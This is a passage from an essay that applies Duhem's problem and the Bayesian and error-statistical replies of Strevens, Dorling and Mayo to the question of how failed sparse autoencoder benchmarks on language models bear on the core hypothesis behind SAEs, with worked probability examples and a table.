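Michael Strevens pointed out in 2001 that a failed prediction can affect a hypothesis in two ways. It tells us that the hypothesis and its auxiliaries are not all true, and its details may also be evidence about the hypothesis directly. Duhem's problem concerns only the first effect, so Strevens calculated that separately. If the core and the auxiliaries are independent, learning only that they don't both hold changes the core's probability to

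P(core) × (1 − P(auxiliaries)) / (1 − P(core) × P(auxiliaries)).

With priors of 0.8 for the core and 0.4 for the auxiliaries, the probability of the core after the failure is 0.48/0.68, or 0.71. If the prior for the auxiliaries is 0.9 instead, it is 0.08/0.28, or 0.29. The core's probability falls further than in the earlier calculation because that one allowed an SAE to fail by chance even if the core and the auxiliaries were all true.

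The earlier calculation left out the direct effect by giving failure the same chance of 0.8 wherever the fault lay. Suppose instead that the chance is 0.9 if the core is false and 0.6 if only the auxiliaries are inadequate. With the auxiliaries at 0.4, the core's probability then falls to 0.64 instead of 0.72. The details of the DeepMind result matter because they can make these chances differ. The sparse classifier's loss is by itself weak evidence of where the fault lies, but the loss of accuracy on reconstructions is direct evidence that the dictionary was missing something. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares Dorling's treatment with Strevens's and nevertheless prefers Dorling's.

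### Mayo's objection

Mayo objects that such calculations only reconstruct a judgement already made. They show what follows from given degrees of belief, but Duhem's problem was to find out which assumption is wrong. A sceptic's priors can put more of the blame on the core. If the sceptic gives the core a prior of 0.4 and the auxiliaries 0.8, the same failure reduces the core to 0.17 and the auxiliaries to 0.72. The sceptic and the enthusiast have both calculated correctly, so the arithmetic can't settle their disagreement.

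She would have researchers test the auxiliaries separately, with tests severe enough that they would probably reveal an error. Her example is the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight. One set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. Eddington was known to favour Einstein, which made his opponents more suspicious. The argument that counted was an analysis of the data that pointed to the mirror, because people could check it whatever they thought of Einstein.

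Mayo also distinguishes having evidence that an auxiliary is false from lacking good evidence that it is true. In Dorling's example, the astronomers knew little about tidal friction, so they weren't justified in blaming Newton's theory. But they hadn't shown that friction was the cause either, and a probability of 0.003 suggests that they had. Defenders of SAEs can make the same mistake if they treat the possibility that a dictionary was too small as evidence that it was. That possibility is a good reason to suspend judgement about the core, but no more than that.

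*How about bust?*, a commentary on this debate, also rejects the Bayesian solution but warns that Mayo risks solving a different problem from Duhem's. One difficulty for her approach is that a separate test of an auxiliary relies on auxiliaries of its own. For instance, the results of the encoder-swapping experiment apply to language models only if artificial activations resemble real ones.

### What varying the auxiliaries achieves

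On either view, researchers learn more by changing or checking the auxiliary assumptions than by arguing over the priors. If they change one assumption and the failure shrinks, they have the kind of positive evidence that Mayo asks for. Smith and colleagues found such evidence when they fine-tuned their SAEs on conversations and closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. The training data were partly at fault, and something else must explain the rest. If researchers instead check the auxiliaries and find them sound, the probability that the auxiliaries are true might rise from 0.4 to 0.9, and the same failure would then count much more heavily against the core.

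How strongly repeated failures count against the core also depends on whether the auxiliaries vary between tests. The table continues the invented example, in which the core starts with a probability of 0.8 and the auxiliaries with 0.4. In one row, every test uses the same auxiliaries, so they are adequate in all tests or in none. In the other, each test uses new auxiliaries, which have an independent 0.4 chance of being adequate.

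| Probability of the core after | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures | 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same auxiliaries each time | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| New auxiliaries each time | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

If repeated tests use the same auxiliaries, a single flaw in them can explain any number of failures. Repeated failures soon make it certain that the core and the auxiliaries aren't both true, and the probability of the core settles at 0.71, the value Strevens's formula gives. If each test uses new auxiliaries, anyone defending the core has to suppose a separate flaw in nearly every test.

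The actual tests fall between the two rows. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the dictionary size and the SAE design, and Smith and colleagues varied the training data. But both studies, like AxBench, relied heavily on Gemma 2 models and the Gemma Scope collection, and all three used ordinary encoders and latents with one direction each. Many of the failures could therefore share a cause. Running the same SAEs on another hundred tasks would add little to the case against the core, while a failure with a dictionary learned by a quite different method would add more.
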